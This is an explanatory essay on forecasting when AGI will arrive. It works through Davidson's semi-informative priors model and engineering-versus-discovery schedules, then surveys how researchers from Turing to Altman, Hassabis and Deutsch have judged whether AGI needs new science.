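Suppose the bridge needs foundations, piers, a deck and approach roads, in that order, and each stage takes two years on average, for an average total of eight years. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the length of each stage follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of finishing it in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already taken. Someone who knows only that the bridge hasn't opened yet should put the chance of it opening within the next year at 0.2% at the start, 12% after four years and 24% after ten.

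In one model of the search for the earthquake signal, seismologists have the same chance of finding it every year, but nobody knows how large that chance is. The best estimate for the first year is 1%, an average over possibilities ranging from a signal that would turn up within a few years to one that would take millennia. Each failed year makes it less likely that the signal is easy to find, so the estimate falls even though the true chance hasn't changed.

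| | Bridge, four listed stages | Signal, one undated discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of success within | 3.5 years | 11 years |
| 50% chance within | 7.3 years | 99 years |
| 90% chance within | 13.4 years | 891 years |
| Chance in the next year, after ten years without success | 24% | 0.9% |
| Even chance of success, after ten years without it, within another | 2.4 years | 109 years |

The forecasts differ in spread as well as in length. The 90% date is about four times as far away as the 10% date for the bridge, and 81 times as far away for the signal. In this model, very long waits for the signal are common enough to make its average waiting time infinite.

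People who can see the building site can predict when the bridge will open much more accurately than people who have only the table. Whatever the date, the chance that it opens within a year is 39% if three stages are complete and 0.2% if none are.

The bridge model treats the stages as independent, which is too simple. Builders who take twice as long as planned over the foundations will often be slow with the deck too, and then a long delay is a reason to expect further delay on the bridge as well. The computing projects that ran 200% over budget show that engineering forecasts can have long tails.

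### Counting failures since 1956

Davidson's 2021 model treats AGI much like the earthquake signal. He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about the sunrise. If someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, the rule puts the chance of another sunrise at (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

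For AGI, the rule counts each year since the field was founded in 1956 as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 20%. But the rule implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. People had good reason to expect it to take longer, even before anyone had tried.

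Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's fixed numbers with four choices:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, which he writes as 1/N.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how strongly the forecaster resists changing that estimate. These are imaginary successes like Laplace's one sunrise.
- The start date says when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial could be a year of work, or a given increase in researchers or computing power.

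After n failed trials, the estimated chance of success on the next one is

1 / (N + n/v)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success, the estimated probability for the next trial falls to 1/200 with one virtual success and to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. With ten, it falls only to 1/110. Ten would suit someone who had seen many similar projects and was sure how hard they were. Davidson prefers to use between a half and one virtual success.

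With one virtual success the formula becomes simple. The first trial fails with probability (N − 1)/N, the second with probability N/(N + 1), the third with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2), and so on. When these are multiplied together, almost everything cancels, and the chance that n trials all fail is

(N − 1) / (N − 1 + n)

An even chance of success therefore comes after N − 1 trials.

He used reference classes, including the 11 ambitious technologies and the mathematical conjectures, to set a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with 1/300 as his central choice. At 1/300, the chance of no AGI in the first 64 years is 299/363, and the chance of none in the first 80 is 299/379. Dividing the second by the first gives a 363/379, or 95.8%, chance of no AGI from 2021 to 2036, given none in the first 64 years. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

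The 64 failures hardly affect this result. They lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who started with 1/300 would have given 64 failures in a row a more than 80% chance. On this model, researchers' long run of failures is weak evidence that AGI is far off, though people sometimes cite it. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 4% must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take many centuries. The other choices also matter little at this first-trial probability. Half a virtual success gives 3.6%, and a start date of 2000 gives 4.8%.

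### Years, researchers or computation

Changing the definition of a trial has a larger effect. AI research has grown much faster than most fields, so if research effort produces AGI, a year of AI research should count for more. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever worked on AI. He treats 4.3% a year, the growth of American research as a whole since 1930, as typical, and estimates from the number of published papers that AI research grows by about 11% a year. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a typical year. The 64 failed years then count as about 159 trials and the next 16 as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/498, or 8%. The chance rises by less than a factor of 2.5 because the past failures also count for more.

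He also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the most computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. To do this, he has to convert research into an equivalent amount of computation. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, and he estimates that total research roughly doubled over the same period. So he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the most expensive system by then costs $100 million to train, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He averages these with results from other methods, some of which start counting failures much later, and gets 15%.

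Choosing what to count is like choosing whether AGI is limited by science or engineering. Someone who counts calendar years treats AGI as an idea that could come in any year. Someone who counts computation expects progress from something companies can buy, as the atomic bomb's planners did with uranium plants. Counting researchers falls in between, since more people can both search for a missing principle and refine a known one. But the resemblance is only partial, because every version of the main model assumes an unknown chance of success per trial and lowers its estimate after each failure, rather than tracking progress through a finite list of stages.

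One of Davidson's side calculations is closer to an engineering forecast because it has an end point. It assumes that AGI needs at least 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly what a human brain does in two weeks, and gives an 80% chance that 10⁴¹ would be enough. The upper figure is his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. Spreading the 80% evenly over the 20 tenfold increases between the two figures gives each increase a 4% chance of producing AGI. By 2020 developers had completed the first 2.7 increases without producing AGI, which raised the chance for each remaining one to about 4.5%. A further 3.3 increases by 2036 would give a 15% chance of AGI, and 6.3 instead would give 28%.

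Here each failed step raises the chance that the next one succeeds, as it does for the bridge, because fewer steps remain. The main model can't represent this. If a forecaster forces it to give a 90% chance of AGI by 10⁴⁰ operations, it puts more than half of the total chance in the first three tenfold increases. He recommends a different distribution for anyone who has an end point, and says his model isn't useful when people can measure what fraction of the work is done. Those are roughly the conditions for an engineering-limited goal, so a forecaster who relies on the model has already nearly classed AGI as science-limited.

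For his overall estimate, he initially gives 30% of the weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then shifts weight towards the versions that assigned the highest probability to AGI not having been built yet. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

These results are from 2021, and several of the years they cover have passed. Davidson calculated that his 8% should fall to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025. In the simple version with calendar years, if 2026 also ends without AGI, 70 trials will have failed, and the chance of success in the remaining 10 will be 10/379, or 2.6%. Shane Legg recently put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 65%.

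Most of that gap comes from evidence he deliberately left out of the model. It gives the probability that someone should assign to AGI if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. Until somebody succeeds, the model's probability for 2036 can only fall, however capable AI systems become. He expected readers to adjust the result, and in 2021 he thought they should lower it for the next few years, partly because AI systems were nowhere near able to do scientific research. That reason is much weaker now that they have solved research problems in mathematics. The 2.6% is best treated as a starting point, because it leaves out nearly everything people now argue about.

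Even when a forecast covers a wide range of dates, people have to choose which ones to prepare for. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people should concentrate on early dates, partly because a world that has changed less is easier to plan for. That may be a sensible way to plan, but it doesn't make an early date more likely.

### Does AI research consist of trials?

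Statisticians call a repeated attempt with the same chance of success each time, such as a coin toss, a Bernoulli trial. Research differs because each year builds on the last, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson discusses this objection in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the academics who reviewed his report. One answer is to start the count later, once success had become possible. Another is to model AGI as several separate achievements, all of which are necessary. The yearly chance of success then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. When he keeps the chance of success in the first century at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to 6.9%.

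The results are this similar only because the model treats the number of remaining achievements as uncertain. By 2020 there might have been only one left. If forecasters know the number, the answer changes a great deal. He illustrates this with Laplace's very optimistic first-trial probability of 50% for each achievement. If one remained in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 20%. With two it would be 4%, and with three 0.8%. For people who think AGI needs only one or two more discoveries, whether it needs one or two could matter more than almost anything else in the model.

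These figures assume that the achievements are independent, which he admits is fairly unrealistic. If researchers had completed 997 out of 1,000, the last three would be no easier in the model than if they had completed none. The model also assumes that people have been attempting every achievement since 1956.

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide, drew a more basic complaint from a commenter, who denies that a "first trial" is a clear-cut event with any sensible probability and calls the approach "useless". The complaint applies to Laplace's rule, which gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years if a trial is a year but 99% if it is a month. Davidson avoids this dependence on trial length by first choosing a probability for a longer period, say 10% in the first 20 years, and working out the first-trial probability from that.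 Shorter trials then get smaller chances, and the forecast hardly changes. He says a forecaster can also drop the trials and treat the formula as a direct statement of belief about how much effort AGI will take. But the forecaster still has to choose the starting probability, and Davidson calls all his arguments for particular values fairly weak.

The economist Robin Hanson, another reviewer, opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to search for them. The version Davidson published in March 2021 lists the four choices and the weights behind the 8% in its summary, and links to a tool where readers can enter their own.

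One objection, from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, points towards an earlier date. The commenter argues that the number of people interested in the timing of AI grows as AGI approaches. If it grows exponentially, half of the people who ask about timing before AGI arrives will ask during the last doubling, so someone asking now is probably close to its arrival. But this argument gives the same answer for any fast-growing field, whatever its goal. It also assumes that interest keeps growing until the goal is reached, when it could level off or collapse first.

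Critics also worry that the model makes absurd goals, such as finding the philosopher's stone, look likely. Davidson replies that a forecaster should give alchemy a much earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability and a large chance of being impossible. This is reasonable, but it means the forecaster has to judge whether a goal is realistic before using the model.

### When nobody knows which account is right

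A forecaster who can't decide between the two categories can assign some probability to each and update those probabilities as the years pass. Davidson illustrates this with a red button. God tosses a coin, and if it lands heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of producing a pop, while if it lands tails, the chance is 1%. Before anyone presses the button, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the probability that the coin landed heads drops from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press drops to 14%.

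Suppose a forecaster splits their belief equally between an engineering account and a discovery account. The engineering account has four stages averaging two years each, as in the bridge example. The discovery account is the model above with N = 100 and one virtual success.

| Years without success | Belief in the engineering account | Chance in the next five years, if engineering | Chance in the next five years, if discovery | Combined chance |
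|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 24% | 4.8% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 44% | 65% | 4.6% | 31% |
| 10 | 23% | 78% | 4.4% | 21% |
| 15 | 6% | 83% | 4.2% | 9% |
| 20 | 1% | 85% | 4.0% | 5% |

The row for ten years is calculated from the chance of going that long without success, which is 26.5% under the engineering account and 99/109, or 90.8%, under the discovery account. The two accounts were considered equally likely at the start, so the probability of the engineering account is now 26.5/(26.5 + 90.8), or 23%. The combined chance of success is 23% of 78% plus 77% of 4.4%, or 21%.

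The combined chance rises at first because, if the engineering account is right, the project is nearing completion. It peaks after about five years, then falls as the project runs so far past the engineering account's schedule that the forecaster stops believing that account. So someone who becomes more confident as the expected date approaches, and much less confident a decade after the project misses it, may be reasoning correctly both times.

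Davidson suspects that replacing his model with another would change its results by less than a factor of two, unless the other model gave particular years a higher probability. An engineering schedule does this, and in this example the combined chance after five years is almost seven times the chance under the discovery account alone.

Belief in the engineering account falls to 1% if the forecaster trusts the original schedule. If each stage takes four years on average instead of two, that belief is still 24% after 20 years, and the combined chance of success in the next five years is 15%. Engineers often underestimate how long their work will take, so a careful forecaster would spread belief over several schedules, and belief in the engineering account would fall more slowly. Seeing which stages are complete would help more, because a late project that has visibly finished three of its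 four stages is very different from one that has finished none, and the table does not distinguish between them.

### A discovery followed by construction

Some goals are limited first by science and then by engineering, as RNA vaccines were. Suppose a discovery follows the model with N = 100 and construction then takes exactly five years. The chance of success in the first five years is zero. To succeed within 20 years, the discovery must come within 15, which has a probability of 15/114, or 13%. The chance of success reaches 50% after 104 years, compared with 99 for the discovery alone, so construction makes little difference to a forecast made at the start.

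The forecast changes greatly once somebody makes the discovery. After 30 years without it, the chance of finishing within the next ten is only 5/134, or about 4%, because the work that follows the discovery takes five years, so the discovery would have to come in the first five. If somebody then makes it, the goal will be reached five years later. The discovery of fission changed the forecast for the bomb almost this suddenly.

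For goals like this, it makes sense to forecast the discovery and watch for it. Davidson suggests something similar for a colony on Mars, which would require years of visible preparation. He thinks his model is no use for predicting when the colony will exist, but might help estimate when the first clear signs of it will appear.

The method works only if people recognise the discovery, and Fermi's group apparently failed to recognise fission in 1934. For AGI, someone who thinks the crucial discovery came with large language models should estimate the time left for construction, while someone who thinks it is still missing should use the wide forecast.

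### What nature allows and what a team can do

A funder deciding on a single proposal faces a smaller version of the same problem. Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, describe a method for the Federation of American Scientists that builds on work by the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan. It splits a project's chance of success into two factors:

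P(success) = P(nature) × P(proposal)

The first factor is the chance that the result is possible, and the second is the chance that the proposed method will achieve it if it is. One example is a plan to test antibodies for 10,000 to 15,000 human proteins by checking whether each antibody stops binding when its protein is absent. Nobody doubts that such tests are possible, so the first factor is close to 1, and the project's chances depend on the team.

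Suppose there is a 50% chance that a usable earthquake signal exists, and a 20% chance that a given team will find it if it does. The team's chance of success is then 10%. If it fails, the chance that a signal exists drops only to 44%, because the team would probably have missed a signal even if there were one. If the team had been 90% likely to find an existing signal, its failure would lower the figure to 9%. Failure by a strong team is therefore much stronger evidence that no signal exists than failure by a weak one. For the antibodies, failure would be evidence only about the team.

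The split also shows what money can change. Wu and Dworkin advise funders to compare a project's chances with their grant and without it, when someone else might still get the result. The chance that nature allows it is the same in both cases, so the grant adds

P(nature) × (P(proposal) − P(other route))

If other researchers had a 5% chance of finding an existing signal without the grant, the grant would add 7.5 percentage points to the total chance of finding a signal. No grant, however large, could raise that total above 50%.

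Nobody yet knows how well reviewers separate the two factors. In their pilot study, Wu and Dworkin asked reviewers only for the overall chance. They think this question is easier to answer and is enough in most cases.

The split does not exactly match the distinction between science-limited and engineering-limited goals. Human brains show that nature allows general intelligence, so for AGI the first factor should be close to 1. The second factor would still be small if nobody knew the governing principle, or if people knew it but the team was short of money. The two factors are more informative about a specific plan. If a company proposes to reach AGI by training ever larger language models, the first factor becomes the chance that enough such training can produce AGI at all, and human brains are no evidence for that.

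## Expert judgement: how AI researchers have classified their own goal

Researchers who disagree about whether AGI needs new science often accept the same facts and differ over how much a builder has to know. They have treated three different things as AGI's governing principle:

- Physics permits AGI. Brains are physical objects, and a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate any machine that someone can describe exactly.
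- Large learning systems improve predictably with scale. Developers can estimate from small models how much lower a larger model's error will be.
- A theory explains what intelligence is. Designers could use it to work out which systems would think. Nobody has such a theory yet.

Suppose a developer is about to train a model ten times larger than its last one and wants to know whether it could run a hospital pharmacy. Since human pharmacists do this work, the developer can infer that some machine could physically do it, but not that this model could. A scaling law may predict very accurately how well the model will guess the next word of a text, but not whether it will detect dangerous drug interactions. With a theory of intelligence, the developer might be able to predict that before paying for the training.

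Physical possibility is not enough to count as a governing principle, just as it was not enough for Drexler's molecular assemblers. A full theory of intelligence would count, but builders may not need one, since Smeaton improved the steam engine without a theory of heat. Most of the dispute is therefore about scaling. If lower prediction error reliably brings every ability that makes up AGI, scaling laws are the governing principle and AGI is engineering-limited. If it brings only some of those abilities, scaling laws are more like the formulas that fusion researchers fit to data from past tokamaks, which work near the range of machines already built.

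### Turing's estimate and the Dartmouth summer

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that getting a machine to play well was mainly a programming problem, and he estimated the work much as an engineer would. He said he would be surprised if the machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage, about 125 megabytes. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that at this rate sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years if they discarded nothing.

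Turing wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. Experimenters would try many such programs and keep the ones that learned best. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine. He had already tried to teach such a machine himself, without much success.

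Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 in five-minute conversations, after instructing it to adopt a human persona. Interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time. This came about 25 years later than Turing predicted, but the method was recognisably the one he had proposed. Developers train such models instead of writing out what they should say, and don't fully understand what happens inside them.

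Turing's estimates of the hardware were much further off. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, contains 175 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 digits each, they take up about 2,800 times the storage he allowed. He also thought that computers probably didn't need to get any faster. Training GPT-3 at a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of the machines he knew, would have taken about ten trillion years.

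Frisch and Peierls were also badly wrong about their most important number, but other physicists knew from theory which measurement would correct it. Turing described his goal as an engineering problem before anyone knew enough to make it one. He had no theory connecting a machine's storage to its ability to hold a conversation, so nobody could have corrected his figure without building the machine.

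Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for money to bring ten men together for two months. It started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal offered only a "significant advance" on one or more problems, such as using language or forming abstractions, though people sometimes remember it as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer. John McCarthy, the young mathematician who led the project, was more hopeful about his own work. Hertog (2026) quotes him hoping to have a model of an intelligent machine by the summer of 1956.

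Like Turing, McCarthy and colleagues thought that the main obstacle was people's inability to write the programs, not the computers. But writing the programs depended on a good deal of missing science. They wrote that networks of artificial neurons needed more theory, and that nobody had yet stated their idea of how language might work precisely or worked out examples of it. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy admitted that he had been far too optimistic. Nilsson writes in *John McCarthy* (2012) that McCarthy thought the workshop had not accomplished much, though it brought together four researchers who went on to found the field.

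### What the optimists thought they had found

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, which later published Davidson's model. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first reasoning programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, guessed in 1962 that machines would be doing the hardest science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far beyond human intellect to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation".

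Some of these forecasters were confident because they thought that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that researchers could isolate them by studying one demanding task, such as chess. If they had been right, solving chess would have been AI's equivalent of discovering fission. But the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 did it largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and it couldn't do much else.

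Minsky also underestimated the hardware needed. In 1961 he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who died in 2002, was on the same panel. He said he was no expert on computers and asked whether he would live to see such bets settled.

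Some of the embarrassing quotations are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and people still repeat the line. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found enough other errors in the article to doubt the quotation. He also points out that most early AI papers gave no forecast. Scientists who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the surviving forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

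Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal too. By 1961 he suspected that recognising patterns or translating languages well would need a different kind of computer, in which no component had a simple job that anyone could describe. He thought designing one might be very difficult and require penetrating insights, but that suitable hardware would probably be ready if anyone had those insights. In 1963 he said not to expect spectacular results from brain-like networks for another decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

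Shannon's description fits the neural networks behind today's language models quite well. He was wrong about the hardware, because these networks run on ordinary digital chips, though they need far more of them than anyone had in the 1960s. Training sets the strengths of the connections, which spared designers much of the difficulty he foresaw.

### McCarthy changes his mind

The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By the end of 1972, McCarthy no longer expected this. In notes arguing that the Pentagon's research agency should keep funding AI, he wrote that researchers had not even fully identified the main problems. He thought AGI needed "some major stroke of genius" and might follow within a few years of one such discovery, or might require many in succession. He thought no one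 could estimate the time needed more precisely than between five and 500 years.

This is close to a definition of a science-limited goal. McCarthy couldn't list the tasks, and the longest time in his forecast was 100 times the shortest, a spread much like the one in the earthquake signal forecast. He also saw that the forecast would change suddenly once somebody made the discovery.

McCarthy's range of "five to 500 years" is almost impossible to refute, since it runs from 1977 to 2472. He didn't state how likely he thought the early dates were, so nobody can score it as a forecast. He was also asking for long-term funding, which gave him a motive to insist that AI was a long-term project. Muehlhauser could trace the line back only to 1977 and was unsure how early McCarthy had held this view, but the notes show that he held it by 1972, when the early optimism was fading.

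McCarthy (2004) gave the same range in slides for a talk more than thirty years later. He asked whether human-level AI would come from "more of the same", such as computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written facts in a database of common sense, or bigger neural nets. He answered no. He thought AI most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and doubted that his own would be enough.

McCarthy seems to have been right that new ideas were necessary, but to have underestimated what scale could do once people had them. Networks about a million times bigger can now do many things on his list of requirements, such as discussing what would have happened if another car had come over the hill, so his answer about neural nets looks wrong if taken literally. But size was not the only change. In 2004 researchers had trouble training networks with many layers, and Google researchers did not publish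 the transformer, the design behind most language models, until 2017. Simply enlarging the networks of 2004 would probably have given disappointing results.

Go offers a clearer test, because McCarthy explained why he thought Go programs were so weak. He said that a player has to analyse separate parts of the board and then consider how they interact, and that logicians had hardly begun to formalise this kind of reasoning. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players by combining neural networks with search, although nobody had yet formalised that reasoning.

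McCarthy wrote in the same slides that a learning system might reach human level without anyone gaining the understanding he was looking for. Nilsson quotes his complaint that people "understand human mental processes only slightly better than a fish understands swimming". Fish swim well without understanding swimming, so the comparison may give more reason for optimism about building such a system than he intended.

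McCarthy was better at recognizing that AI was missing something than at predicting where it would come from. He still doubted neural networks in his 2007 interview with the Computer History Museum, where he used them as his example of an idea that wins funding and then fails to produce human-level intelligence right away. He added that nobody can know when someone will have a new idea. Five years later a neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched to the method.

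### Altman, Amodei and Karpathy: mostly engineering

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the engineering case in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that the least likely part of the work was over, because the hard-won scientific insights behind models such as GPT-4 and o3 would take AI "very far". If AGI is compared to the atomic bomb, his view is that fission has been discovered and the remaining work is closer to building the plants. His claim leaves open how far those insights will take AI and whether they are enough to reach AGI.

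Altman's later statements are harder to reconcile. In December 2025 he told a podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, according to Windows Central. But The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025) reports that he was also waiting for a breakthrough in memory that would let AI remember every detail of a user's life. In February 2026 he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, or come very close. A few days later he called this a "spiritual" statement and said that AGI would need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably not a big one. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks. By September, with the release of Astra, he was again suggesting that AGI might have arrived.

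The remark about medium-sized breakthroughs is his most informative, because it makes AGI sound like a goal that people reach by trial and measurement. A goal that needs many small advances can also be easier to date than one that needs a single large advance. Suppose AGI requires ten advances in succession, and each takes a year on average, with the same chance of arriving in any month. There is a 10% chance that all ten will be finished within 6.2 years and a 90% chance within 14.2 years. If AGI instead requires a single discovery with the same average wait of ten years, there is a 10% chance that it will arrive within about one year and a 90% chance within about 23 years.

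To make a forecast of the narrower kind, Altman would need to know roughly how many advances were left and how quickly they were coming, and "a lot" does not specify how many. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his date as news in June, but Altman had given it the previous September, before most of these statements.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued more consistently. He helped to document the scaling laws while at OpenAI, and in 2017 he wrote an internal paper on what he called the "big blob of compute", arguing that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients: computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and a goal for the model that still works at very large scale. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still believed this. He suggested that models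 might not need continual learning, because they already know so much from training and can pick up the rest from long documents that users give them.

According to Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI might outperform people at a wide range of important tasks in as little as a year or two. But Anthropic, his company, doesn't spend as if that date were certain. He told Patel that it could go bankrupt if it bought computing power on the assumption of very fast growth and the growth came a year late. So he may be confident that the method works but much less sure about the schedule.

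Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, sees AGI as mostly an engineering problem, but in October 2025 he told Patel that it was still about a decade away. He listed several missing abilities, including continual learning, and considered them difficult but solvable problems. He based his estimate partly on self-driving cars. He had taken a nearly perfect ride in one around 2014, but companies then spent years improving their reliability from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and each step took about as much work as the last.

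In the same interview, Karpathy was dismissive of AI agents that write code, but by February 2026 he was telling programmers that these agents had started to work the previous December. His change of view shows how quickly a well-informed judgement of what AI can't do may become outdated. It doesn't show that AGI is near, since coding is one of the easiest skills for a computer to practise and check.

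### Hassabis, Sutskever, LeCun and Deutsch: new ideas

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks AGI may still need one or two breakthroughs as big as the transformer or AlphaGo. But in late 2025 he said that scaling would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He said DeepMind divided its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas. He put the chance of AGI by 2030 at around 50%.

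If one discovery is missing, a 50% chance in five years is about 13% a year, more than twenty times the rate at which mathematicians settle famous conjectures. That isn't absurd, since thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for the missing idea and AI research has produced several important ones since 2012. But Hassabis is unusual among people who think AGI needs new science, because he expects the discoveries to come almost as quickly as engineering milestones.

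Ilya Sutskever, who was one of the strongest believers in scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist, has publicly changed his mind. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that AI was returning to an "age of research", though with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, and a person to a student who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and later has the better career. He said afterwards that more scaling would still bring improvements but that something important would be missing. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in five to twenty years.

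The philosopher Raphaël Millière has a similar doubt about how much models learn from each example. He told Scienceline that an image generator could draw a pelican riding a bicycle but kept producing the same picture when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican. A seven-year-old girl drew the reversed scene at once. Newer models may well pass this test. Millière thinks the key might be a learning method that needs much less data.

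Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to language models' reliance on text. He has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text, and he thinks most knowledge of the physical world never gets written down. He wants systems that predict the consequences of actions in an abstract model of the world, instead of predicting the next word. He made the same argument with his driving example in November 2026, after Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis. He considers success in mathematics weak evidence about AGI, because proofs consist of symbols and a computer can check them.

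The physicist David Deutsch thinks AGI needs a new theory of knowledge. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that the laws of physics guarantee that AGI is possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he thought the field had made no progress towards it in six decades, and that no philosopher or programmer knew how people create new explanations. He thought a single idea might be all that was missing, though it would have to be one of the best anyone has ever had. He therefore didn't conclude that AGI was far away.

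Deutsch accepts that AGI is physically possible, but he gives little weight to scaling and insists that building AGI requires an explanatory theory. His argument is the purest case for calling AGI science-limited, but the steam engine is a serious problem for it. Engineers improved steam engines for a century without understanding heat, so they might also build a machine that creates explanations without understanding how it does so. Deutsch could answer that Newcomen's engine pumped water from the start, whereas he thinks AI systems have no creativity for engineers to improve.

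Deutsch has since made some concessions. When he met Altman in Berlin in September 2025, he said he had once thought that a computer would have to be an AGI to hold an open-ended conversation, and that ChatGPT had proved him wrong. Altman asked him to imagine a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would probably convince him, and Altman accepted it as a test.

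### Interests and changes of mind

Most of these researchers' views suit their companies. Altman and Amodei have to persuade investors to pay for enormous data centres, which make most sense if scaling works. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and treats his essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade. Sutskever's new company has much less computing power than OpenAI, so a return to research would help it compete. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. Deutsch has no commercial interest in the question, but he also hasn't built an AI system.

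These interests don't show that anyone is insincere, since people also choose jobs that match their beliefs. Statements that the speaker had reason to avoid deserve more weight. Altman had little to gain by taking back his claim that OpenAI had nearly built AGI. Sutskever made his name with scaling, yet he too conceded that more is missing than he had suggested. Deutsch made the opposite concession, admitting that he had been wrong about conversation and that machines can do more without a theory than he had thought.

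Outsiders can also be right when the experts are wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI that researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented. Muehlhauser expected to find it poor, but concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the time, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser admits he can't be sure he would have thought so in 1965, without knowing what happened next.

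### What surveys of researchers can show

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Some 76% answered that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The question was too broad to show that most researchers consider AGI science-limited, though people often cite the 76% figure as evidence that they do. Altman could answer "unlikely" because he expects many medium-sized breakthroughs, Hassabis because he expects one or two large ones, and Deutsch because he thinks the whole approach is mistaken. The 76% may therefore include people who expect AGI by 2030 and people who don't expect it this century. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. At the time, companies had only recently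 begun training models to reason at length before answering. Some respondents may have counted this as a current approach, and others as the kind of new idea they thought was necessary.

The results also depend on who was surveyed. Academics rarely have the money to train the largest models, so many respondents had no direct experience of scaling one up. People at the big laboratories know more about scaling but have a stake in the answer, so neither group is obviously the better one to ask.

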